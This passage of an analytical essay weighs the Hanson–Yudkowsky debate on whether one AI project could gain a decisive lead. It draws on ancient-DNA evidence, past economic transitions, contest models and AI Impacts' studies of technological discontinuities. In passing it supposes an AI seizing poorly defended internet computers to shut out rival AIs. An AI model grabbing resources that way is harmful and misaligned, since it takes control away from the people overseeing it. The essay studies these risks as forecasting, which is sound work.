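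Hanson's explanation, that locals learned quickly enough to survive, also looks doubtful for Europe. LaPolice and colleagues simulated individuals who move, mate, compete for food and die on a map of Europe, where hunter-gatherers sometimes learn to farm from nearby farmers. The learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 ancient individuals was about 0.1% a year, which means that at the frontier only one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer each year. In a simpler version of the simulation, rates above 0.3% pushed farmer ancestry below half across most of the map. So a small amount of copying would have been enough to produce Hanson's figures, but there was less than that.

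A faster-growing group can take over by outnumbering everyone else, so high farmer ancestry need not mean that farmers killed the people they met. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) modelled the route through the Balkans into central Europe. It estimated that the farmers' effective population (roughly, the number of people who pass on genes) was about five times the hunter-gatherers', that direct competition was limited, and that the two groups mixed more as time went on. At a ratio of five to one, if each person contributes equally to the next population, farmers supply 83% of its ancestry.

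By contrast, *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* finds that early farmers in central Anatolia got much of their ancestry from the hunter-gatherers already living there, who had evidently taken up farming themselves. People close to where farming began became farmers, and their descendants replaced people further away.

The African evidence is also mixed, though much of it points to more displacement than Hanson thought. People speaking Bantu languages began to spread from western Africa 6,000 to 4,000 years ago, and farming spread with at least part of that migration. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimates that its Angolan and Mozambican samples have 99% and 97% Bantu-speaker-related ancestry, and describes almost complete replacement across large parts of the continent. But *The genetic legacy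 of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, which draws on 1,763 participants, finds significant gene flow from local groups into the newcomers. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* notes that some hunter-gatherer peoples, including the Hadza of eastern Africa, also survived as distinct populations.

The evidence from Bali is too limited to correct Hanson either way. In *Balinese Y-Chromosome Perspective on the Peopling of Indonesia*, Karafet, Lansing and colleagues (2005) found that the expansion of Austronesian farmers had a "profound effect" on Balinese male lines, and that about 12% of those lines appear to have come from India. But Y chromosomes show only descent from father to son. Geneticists still have no genomes from before farming in western Indonesia, so they cannot test directly whether the earlier inhabitants' descendants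 remained there, as *Reconstructing the west-east genetic division in Indonesia using ancient genomes* acknowledges.

With these corrections, Hanson's steady decline in inequality looks more like a single drop between farming and industry. Early humans replaced their rivals almost everywhere, and early farmers did so across much of Europe and Africa, but the pioneers of industry did not replace theirs.

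### Income and empire

That drop depends on counting descendants, and Hanson gave no figures for income. Individual Western Europeans have clearly gained, since they are now several times richer than the average person, a much larger gap than any in 1500.

The change in Western Europe's share of world output is less clear. Hanson put the region at about 4% of world population in 2008. If its people earn three times the world average, they receive 12% of world income, which is less than the region's 18% of world population in 1500. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where many descendants of Western Europeans live, add about another 5% of the world's people. If people in those countries earn four times the average, the combined share is 32%, or about 1.8 times the 18%. The gain was larger around 1950, when much of Asia was still poor and all these countries together probably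 produced a little over half of world output. That would be about three times the 18%, close to the figure for descendants.

Britain's own income fits Hanson's account well. Britain industrialised first, but its income per person today is close to that of France or Germany.

Political control gives a very different result. Around 1920, the British Isles had between 2% and 3% of the world's people, while the British Empire governed roughly a quarter, about ten times as many. By 1914, European states and the countries their settlers had founded ruled most of the world's land. Industrialization doesn't explain all of this, because Spain conquered Mexico and Peru more than two centuries before the first steam-powered factories, and the East India Company was taking over Bengal before James Watt improved the steam engine. The British Empire also broke up within a few decades of its peak. Still,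 the industrial transition was not mild by this measure, and the worry about a first mover in AI is mostly about control.

### Three reasons for the decline

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three possible reasons why later pioneers gained less.

One is that a head start lasting a fixed fraction of each economic doubling now spans fewer human generations. *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson also wrote in 2008, for IEEE Spectrum, gives the doubling times needed to estimate the size of this effect. The table assumes 25-year generations and a group whose population grows 1% per generation relative to its rivals' for one full economic doubling.

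| Economy | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Gain relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 10,000 | more than 10⁴³-fold |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 1.43-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | 1.006-fold |

Since no population can grow 10⁴³-fold, the figure means that the rivals would disappear long before the doubling ended. In the industrial economy, the same advantage would be too small to notice.

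Hanson's next reason is that information spreads more easily. Unless groups can learn from one another, a good idea can spread only if the people who have it displace the people who don't. In the later debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson called this the main reason that farming and industry produced less inequality, and he gave shared standards part of the credit. Ancient DNA undermines his figure for farming but supports this reasoning, because European farmers displaced hunter-gatherers much as he would predict for groups that hardly copied one another.

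The remaining reason is interdependence. As a cotton mill grows, it makes its suppliers of coal, machines and raw cotton richer, and it cannot destroy them without harming itself. Hanson used this to explain why Britain gained so little on its neighbours. He inferred that small groups find it harder to displace others as the world becomes interdependent on larger scales. But interdependence protects only those inside the network. Many outsiders became colonies, including some that were also suppliers, such as India's cotton growers.

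### Do the reasons apply to AI?

Hanson considered easier copying and wider interdependence fairly robust trends, but he was less sure of the argument from generations. He expected the economy to double every week to month after the next transition. A program that copied itself once an hour would go through 168 generations in a week and 720 in a month, far more than the 36 in a farming-era doubling. The copies would need chips to run on, which may slow this down a lot. But if AI systems are the descendants that matter, the argument from generations could easily imply *more* inequality.

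A reader of the post challenged the argument from copying, writing that farming and factories are hard to keep secret because rivals can see how they work, while an AI whose code never leaves its owner's server is extremely difficult to reverse-engineer. This is a good objection to the idea that information always leaks more over time. However, keeping code secret doesn't hide what a system can do, and employees can take ideas with them when they change jobs. How much copying slows or speeds up depends on facts about the AI industry that we can't learn from the history of farming.

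The same reader also made a point that weakens the argument from interdependence. Workers displaced by industry could move to other parts of the economy, but AI might take over most of the economy. A developer that needs chip makers, power companies and paying customers has to share some of its gains with them. It would have much less reason to share if its AI systems could fill all those roles.

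A history of moderate gains does not rule out dominance, because even a moderate gain can be alarming if the leader starts with a large share. If OpenAI's 28% share of the computing capacity used by the five leading American developers grew by the factor of 2.8 that Hanson's figures imply for the industrial revolution, it would reach 78%. With the same growth, its share of the world's stock of AI chips would rise only from 9% to about 25%. These calculations illustrate the point but do not forecast a company's growth, because Hanson's factor is an upper limit on one region's gain in descendants.

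### Can three or four cases support a forecast?

Hanson called his method an outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring most of the details of the new one. It works best with many cases that resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson had at most four transitions to work from (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and he conceded in IEEE Spectrum that the earlier ones are more speculative.

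With so few cases, chance can easily produce a trend. If first movers' gains came in a random order, they would shrink steadily across three transitions one time in six, and across four one time in 24. The new evidence makes it hard to say whether early humans or early farmers displaced their rivals more thoroughly, so the safest remaining claim is that industry produced the smallest gain of the three. That would happen by chance one time in three.

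The measures also change from case to case. Hanson used metabolism for multicellular organisms, ancestry for farmers and any descent at all for industry. One reader of *History of Transition Inequality* objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that humans find interesting.

Yudkowsky also objected to the choice of cases. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class of past events that gives the answer it wants. One commenter had dismissed the intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true, while Hanson grouped it with sudden accelerations in growth. Yudkowsky chose his own cases too. During the debate he asked Hanson about the two previous times something took over the world, and made clear that he didn't mean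 farming or industry. He evidently meant the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, both of which succeeded overwhelmingly.

Hanson responds persuasively to the example of the first self-copying molecule by pointing out that it had no partners with whom to share or trade improvements, while an AI project today has many. Yudkowsky acknowledges in Hanson and Yudkowsky that the molecule had no such partners.

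Hanson argued that people always understand new things through concepts they developed for old ones, and that economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades. He also complained that Yudkowsky's rival theory included no estimate of how unequal the next transition would be. Yudkowsky thought that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion.

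His deeper objection was that the outside view fails when the causes themselves change. He accepted that it beats detailed speculation when a problem is one of many with similar causes, such as guessing how late a project will finish. His example of where it fails was Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so it is a poor guide to a world in which the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. House prices also rose for years and then fell, even though their causes had not changed so drastically.

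Asked about the series of growth rates, Hanson put the chance of "the previous series not continuing roughly as it has" at between a quarter and a half. His estimate didn't cover the decline in inequality, but the evidence for that decline is thinner, so it would be odd to trust it more than the growth series.

That concession limits how well the historical pattern can support Hanson's estimate. Suppose a single AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful only if the pattern broke. To keep the overall chance below Hanson's 1%, the chance of such a takeover after a break would have to be below 4% if the probability of a break is 25%, and below 2% if it is 50%. Past transitions cannot justify numbers that small, because they only show what happened while the pattern held. Hanson needed a separate argument, and he relied on the claim that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights,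 which no single team is likely to have to itself.

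## Could one breakthrough put a single team far ahead?

Hanson based that claim partly on the history of a real laboratory. He came to it through UberTool, his imaginary firm with a closed loop of tools that improve one another. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, all of them improve quickly together, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

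Of the people Hanson knew of, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext, email and videoconferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because it would not have given him the small insights that a large community of builders and users gradually collects.

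Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse makes a programmer a little faster but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing. This objection is fair, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a loop that also improves the inventor. It does suggest, though, that seeing the right ideas decades early isn't enough to take over an industry.

### What spreads competitors apart

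Hanson published his list of fifteen factors three days after raising Engelbart's case, and Yudkowsky added several more. They fall into a few groups.

Outcomes vary more among competitors when their resources are unequal, and more still when winning one round helps a firm win the next, which is called cumulative advantage. The spread also grows when competitors work longer before their work is evaluated, or when a firm can easily take and defend something valuable. Yudkowsky added exclusive control as another factor. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep rival AIs off them.

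He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Recursivity on its own may not widen a relative lead. If two firms reinvest everything and both grow by 20% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if the leader starts 10% larger and grows by 22% a year while the other grows by 20%, its lead reaches 30% after ten years.

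Teams' results also vary more when they depend on a few crucial choices. Suppose a perfect product scores 100, and each team has an even chance of getting any design choice right. If a single choice determines the score, a team gets either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50 points. With ten equally important choices it is about 16 points, and with a thousand it is about 1.6. Structural differences between competitors, a related factor that Yudkowsky identifies, have a similar effect because very different designs are more likely to produce very different results.

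Copying narrows the gap between competitors. Leaks let followers imitate the leader, and shared standards help them use what leaks out. Legal barriers to sharing help keep the gap wide. Yudkowsky thought motives mattered too. Engelbart could happily share the mouse with fellow scientists, but teams that have different values, or that think only the first to finish will gain anything, have much less reason to share.

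Mutual dependence also narrows the spread, as Hanson thought it had between Britain and its neighbours. Antitrust rules and binding agreements to divide the proceeds do too. Sharing deals, such as firms owning large stakes in one another, can narrow or widen the spread, because they make firms more willing to exchange information but less concerned if another firm wins.

The outcome also depends on customers. If each firm can find its own niche, all of them may survive. Buyers who insist on the best product widen the spread in sales, as with the lawn mowers. Network effects can also give one product most of the market, whether or not it is the best.

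Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed about this list but emphasised different items when considering AI. Yudkowsky paid most attention to recursivity and cumulative advantage. Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to limit the winner's gain, as in the farming and industrial transitions.

### Architecture or content

By 2011 the two men were arguing mainly about whether a few choices would be crucial. They distinguished a mind's architecture, which is its general design for learning and reasoning, from its content, which is the mass of facts, skills and routines that it has picked up. Hanson's summary in *Debating Yudkowsky* sets out how a breakthrough in architecture could let one team win:

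1. Many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. Using them requires a differently built brain, so ordinary people can't benefit from them.
2. One team discovers such an insight and builds an AI around it.
3. The AI finds further insights faster than all the teams that share their results put together, and it rebuilds itself around each one.
4. It becomes so good at learning that, within weeks, it knows more than the rest of the world combined.

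Hanson did not count fast chips or editable code as insights, because every team has them. Yudkowsky had relied on both in the debate. He compared a laptop running at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about two hundred times a second, and said that a mind sped up a million times would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. Hanson was right that speed favours nobody if everyone has it, but it makes any delay matter more. At that speed, a rival one week behind is about 19,000 subjective years of thinking behind.

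Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, though he later said that one or two might be enough. He admitted that this was mostly intuition. His more concrete argument was that the human genome holds only 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, so the brain's design has to be fairly simple. The genome's size limits how complicated a brain's initial design can be, but we can infer little from it about how much the brain must then learn, which is what Hanson meant by content.

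Hanson compared minds to cities. New York has many design flaws, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's strength comes from the millions of people already there doing specific things.

### Humans, chimpanzees and the other arguments for insight

Two of Yudkowsky's six reasons for expecting powerful insights were about chimpanzees. Their line separated from ours only about five million years ago, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours, though some are smaller. Yet humans dominate the planet, and no chimpanzee does science. Yudkowsky noted that even Kanzi, an ape who learned a surprising amount by watching researchers teach his mother, never did. He argued that if such a small change in design made such a large difference, another small change might do the same.

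One of Hanson's two replies was that almost no animals can be domesticated, so chimpanzees may fail in human society because they won't take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson answered that they could do a lot of jobs, even in laboratories, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't do the research.

His other, much better reply was that humans developed language and could pass on what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it to keep building on. Chimpanzees couldn't copy this ability or trade with humans, so they gained nothing from it. This explains both why humans pulled ahead and why the gain stayed with them, without requiring a large change in brain design.

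But it also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. His scenario requires a threshold at which a small improvement suddenly produces an enormous gain, whether or not the improvement counts as architecture. Hanson asked how many more such thresholds there were, and we can't tell from the human case. One reader of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested that a single group might secretly take the last short step from chimpanzee-level to human-level agents, even if AI progress had been gradual and public until then. This is plausible only if the last step really is short.

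Yudkowsky's argument from IQ is weaker. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he took this correlation as a sign that some general feature of brain design matters for all mental tasks. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from differences in brain chemistry, from tasks that draw on one another, or from capable people having children together. Yudkowsky had also undermined his own argument by telling the same audience that all healthy people have the same mental machinery. If so, differences between them can't show what better machinery would do, though they might still show that having more of some basic resource helps with almost every task.

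His example was science, a single invention that had sped up progress in many unrelated fields. According to Hanson, science needed enough people and communication to work, and nobody's brain had to change. He thought people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, though he had no direct evidence of this. Even if science counts as a powerful general insight, its practitioners published their results, and the benefits spread far beyond the first scientific societies.

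Yudkowsky's remaining reasons for thinking that architecture gives huge gains were that people make systematic errors in reasoning and that researchers working on general AI concentrated on architecture. Hanson replied that many of these errors come from sensibly trading accuracy for speed, and that a small community's interest in architecture does little to prove the gains are huge.

### Hanson's case for many small insights

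Hanson gave five reasons of his own. The broadest came from economic research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence has the widest scope because it covers every mental task. This is a good reason to start out sceptical of any claim that one idea will change everything, but it can't rule such an idea out. Hanson accepted that the origin of humans and nuclear weapons were exceptions.

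He also argued that the first humans, farmers and industrialists gained a faster growth rate rather than an immediate jump in numbers, which suggested that all three had found better ways to spread innovations. However, thousands of copies of one AI could share innovations among themselves without telling anyone outside the company that runs them, so better ways of sharing might help one project more than the rest of the world.

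Two more of his reasons came from AI research, where he had worked for nine years. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods at a larger scale. The second observation turned out to be very accurate.

The remaining reason was the career of Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program Yudkowsky most admired. Eurisko could modify itself, but its improvement slowed and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and he began entering facts by hand into a huge database called Cyc. Hanson acknowledged that by 2011 Cyc still didn't learn quickly. Yudkowsky called this a small piece of evidence against Hanson's view, because Lenat had given Cyc a great deal of content.

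Even if Hanson was right about small insights, they can add up to a sudden jump. He gave the example of a human brain emulation, which doesn't work at all if it is only almost right. If computing power was already cheap when a team got the last detail right, that team could run many copies at once. Hanson thought computing would more likely still be expensive then, which would weaken the team's advantage. A reader of one of his later posts gave the first nuclear bomb as another example of small advances adding up. Its 22-kiloton explosion depended on combining many improvements that produced no explosion separately.

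Another reader of the 2011 debate argued that Hanson's case doesn't cover a country that has a large part of the world's researchers and keeps secrets better than a company does. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the reader thought four years would be a very long time once AI reached human level. Hanson reportedly considered the American bomb project a wartime anomaly. He said in the debate that a country usually gets more from a technology by adding it to the world's common pool, unless the technology has a clear and immediate military use.

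### What deep learning has shown

Developers now build leading AI systems by deep learning, which means training large networks of simple artificial neurons on data. Both men discussed an early result, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2017 it reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had proved unnecessary and the program was simpler than its predecessor.

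Hanson compared the AlphaGo Zero result to a large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He also said he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. AlphaGo Zero was narrow, and Go is unusually well suited to learning without people, because a program can play millions of games under perfectly known rules.

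*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scorecard, compares the debate's predictions with what happened afterwards. It covers five questions it treats as fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Leading systems don't need it |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, narrowly | AI is far ahead |
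| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Developers reuse and even merge trained networks |
| Do improvements to one project help others? | Rarely | Increasingly | One improved design can help with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Progress has depended on huge increases in computing power |

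Hanson wins three of the five, and his overall record on the scorecard is a little better. The result on computing power especially weakens the picture of a brain in a box in a basement. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. The current era of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose developers used graphics chips to make it far larger than earlier ones. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled roughly every six months.

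However, Hanson was badly wrong about how machines would acquire their content. He predicted in 2008 that AI able to use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing, without anyone entering the facts by hand. Yudkowsky came closer in 2011, when he imagined an AI that would rapidly absorb much of its content from the internet. But he was wrong that it would need only a cheap machine and a handful of brilliant insights.

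Deep learning has combined two features that the debaters usually kept apart. One general method produces systems that can translate, write code and discuss medicine, as Yudkowsky would have expected. These systems are also expensive and full of learned human content, which fits Hanson's view. According to the scorecard, later game-playing systems also needed human data, unlike AlphaGo Zero. That is true of DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, but OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned by playing against itself.

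The number of insights is still hard to settle. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which fits Hanson's view. But someone could reply that both models share one basic design, the Transformer, and that finding it was a single large insight. Google researchers published that design in 2017 and rivals adopted it. As far as anyone can tell, the largest recent insight helped the whole field and did not put its discoverers far ahead.

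Scale has also changed which of Hanson's factors matter most, because a team that can spend ten times as much on computing power as its rivals no longer needs a secret insight to get ahead. Unequal resources and cumulative advantage could therefore concentrate AI development even if crucial insights are rare and leak quickly.

### What the debaters have said since

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had fit his view better than Hanson's. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, but said this was because reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own was. He said much the same about GPT-3, which used a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had argued it would.

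It is hard to give him full credit for that. According to the scorecard, the debate contains no clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise widely, though it does contain the related claim that an AI as good as people at, say, biology research could also learn many other jobs. When Christiano argued with Yudkowsky in 2021, he said that each of them could read past events as support for his own view, and he asked for bets on the future instead.

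In about 2018, Hanson proposed a test of his view: if AI advances arrive in unusually large lumps, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. In most fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent AI research to fit that distribution too. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his broader claim that, measured this way, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field.

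This test is probably too weak to settle the matter. Researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, so the same curve could appear in a field with a few huge advances and in one with none. Hanson noted a version of this problem, that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. He thought this unlikely and suggested also looking at the value of patents.

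In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) considered a different kind of lumpiness, which is whether AI would come as one large system or many small ones. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, with no single agent able to do everything. Drexler's critics replied that one system trained on a whole task usually outperforms a collection of parts. Hanson compared their argument to Marx's prediction that each industry would end up with one giant firm. Most economists now think that firms grow large only when they have particular reasons to make things themselves, such as a need for close coordination. Hanson complained that people worried about AI ignore this history.

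So far the critics look closer to the truth about the products, because one language model now does work that used to require a separate program for each task. Several companies sell such models, so none has a monopoly. But being ahead matters more than it did, because a company with the best general model may have the best product in dozens of markets at once.

Hanson has kept to his main view. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition within the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. According to the scorecard, he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% that year, while Yudkowsky put it above 99%. They may have defined catastrophe somewhat differently, but they clearly still disagreed after fifteen years of evidence.

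### Do large prizes encourage risky research?

Competitors can also choose how much risk to take, which neither man considers in his argument about insights. Suppose five laboratories can each follow a safe plan that produces a system of quality 10. One considers trying an untested idea instead, which is equally likely to produce 15 or 5. The average is still 10. But if the best system wins everything and ties are split, the gamble raises that laboratory's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. If each laboratory instead earns revenue in proportion to quality, the gamble lowers its expected share from 20% to about 19%.

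The other four laboratories can reason the same way. If all five gamble independently, each again has a 20% chance of winning. The best system will almost certainly have a quality of 15, but the laboratories' results will be much further apart than before.

Economists study this kind of problem with models of contests. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets each competitor choose any probability distribution over its performance, at a cost. He proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, dividing a fixed total prize more unequally makes performance better on average but riskier.

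A simple case with three laboratories illustrates this. It assumes that a system's cost is proportional to its quality, and compares a single prize for the winner with a prize split equally between first and second place.

1. Let q be the chance that a laboratory's system beats any one rival's. It comes first with probability q² and second with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. Its expected share of the total prize is q² if the winner takes everything. If the top two split the prize, the expected share is half of q² plus half of 2q(1 − q), or q − q²/2.
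3. In equilibrium, each level of quality that a laboratory might choose must cost as much as it earns on average. Otherwise the laboratory would do better to choose a different level.
4. If 1 is the quality whose cost equals the whole prize, quality is therefore q² in the first contest and q − q²/2 in the second, with q equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Average quality is 1/3 in both contests, but its standard deviation is 0.30 when the winner takes everything and 0.15 when two laboratories share the prize. The best of the three systems has an average quality of 0.60 in the winner-take-all contest and 0.45 in the shared-prize contest.

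Whitmeyer's finding that average performance increases relies on the assumption that each further improvement costs no more than the last. AI developers usually face rising costs, because each improvement takes a multiple of the earlier computing power. If cost rises with the square of quality, a winner-take-all prize lowers average quality from 0.56 to 0.50 but still raises the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.29. Such a prize therefore seems more likely to widen the spread in quality than to raise the average.

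His model also assumes that all competitors start out equal. A laboratory that is already ahead has good reason to avoid risk, while one that is behind may lose nothing by gambling. In the earlier example, if the leader is certain to reach 12, a follower that chooses the safe plan reaches 10 and always loses, but one that gambles has a chance of winning. Large prizes can therefore lead to upsets as well as runaway leads.

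A laboratory also needs a risky project that could put it far ahead, and such projects are hard to find if progress comes from a thousand small, independent choices. Even when one exists, it separates competitors only if they make different bets. If all five laboratories try the same untested idea, they all end up with 15 or all end up with 5, and none of them leads.

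## Does AI capability arrive in jumps?

If a breakthrough ever puts one laboratory far ahead, the record of AI progress should contain a point well above the line through earlier systems. How far above depends on how you draw the line. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains one way to measure the distance, using invented numbers:

1. Five years ago a measure stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year.
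2. A new invention takes it to 800, a gain of 200 units.
3. At the old rate, 200 units would have taken 100 years.
4. Only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early. It is a 95-year discontinuity.

The method subtracts the years that actually passed, so catching up to the past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If there is no progress for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

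The researcher still has to decide what shape the old trend had. AI Impacts assumed a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the data clearly followed some other curve. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which entered the record in 1858, shows how much this choice can matter. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the ship about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth in earlier British warships. But the warships' growth rate had been rising, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

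### The largest jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts collected about ninety possible examples of abrupt progress by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for steep graphs. It excluded measures that nobody cares about. In the remaining 38 trends, which covered 21 areas, it found 88 discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least a hundred years.

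Many of those discontinuities came from records so patchy that almost any new data point would have fallen off the trend line. A researcher therefore judged which ones clearly broke with an established trend, and called these "robust". Ten events produced robust discontinuities of at least a hundred years.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
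| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
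| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons can be checked roughly using numbers from one of the study's main researchers (Grace 2020). Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, a fourfold gain. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further 2,250-fold gain. That equals about five and a half fourfold gains, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' more detailed calculation gives about 7,000 years.

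However, an invention can be thousands of years ahead of the previous trend on one measure and unremarkable on a closely related one. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper. Similarly, the first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These trends had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, while the others had 0.7. Some of the record-breakers were commercial failures. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. This suggests that overall usefulness changes more smoothly than any one feature, which gives some support to people who expect gradual progress.

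The 1919 Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but none could beat ships across the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

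Grace also noticed that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be the first sign of a faster trend, though Grace described this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Why there is no base rate for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust discontinuity. According to a comment under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, evidently from a member of the AI Impacts team, the researchers first looked for technologies that someone suspected had jumped, then dropped those that looked unpromising after brief research. The 32% is therefore the share of strong candidates that had such a discontinuity, and shouldn't be read as the chance that AI will have one.

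On average, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. The first figure is more relevant to whether the next AI model will be a jump, and the second to how much of the progress toward advanced AI will come from jumps. Because of how AI Impacts chose the trends, it treats its results as only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

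*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier AI Impacts assessment, gave a low chance of a jump around the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. It found the arguments for treating AI as a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so". After the full study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Her team checked two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition around AlexNet, and found no jump in either equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate.

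### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

For language models, the argument about jumps began with individual skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did much better.

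Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps were often caused by the scoring. On a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two harsh scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly enough.

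Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get all of them right, and each generation of models makes half as many errors as the last. As the error rate per step falls from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the success rate on the whole task rises from about 0.001% to 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who sees only the final answers will think the ability arrived suddenly in the third or fourth generation.

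But sometimes the harsh score is the one that matters. A customer who needs a working program may have little use for one with two fatal mistakes in 50 steps. Schaeffer and his colleagues gave a good reason to think that many sudden gains are predictable if you measure the right thing beforehand, but those gains may still have sudden effects.

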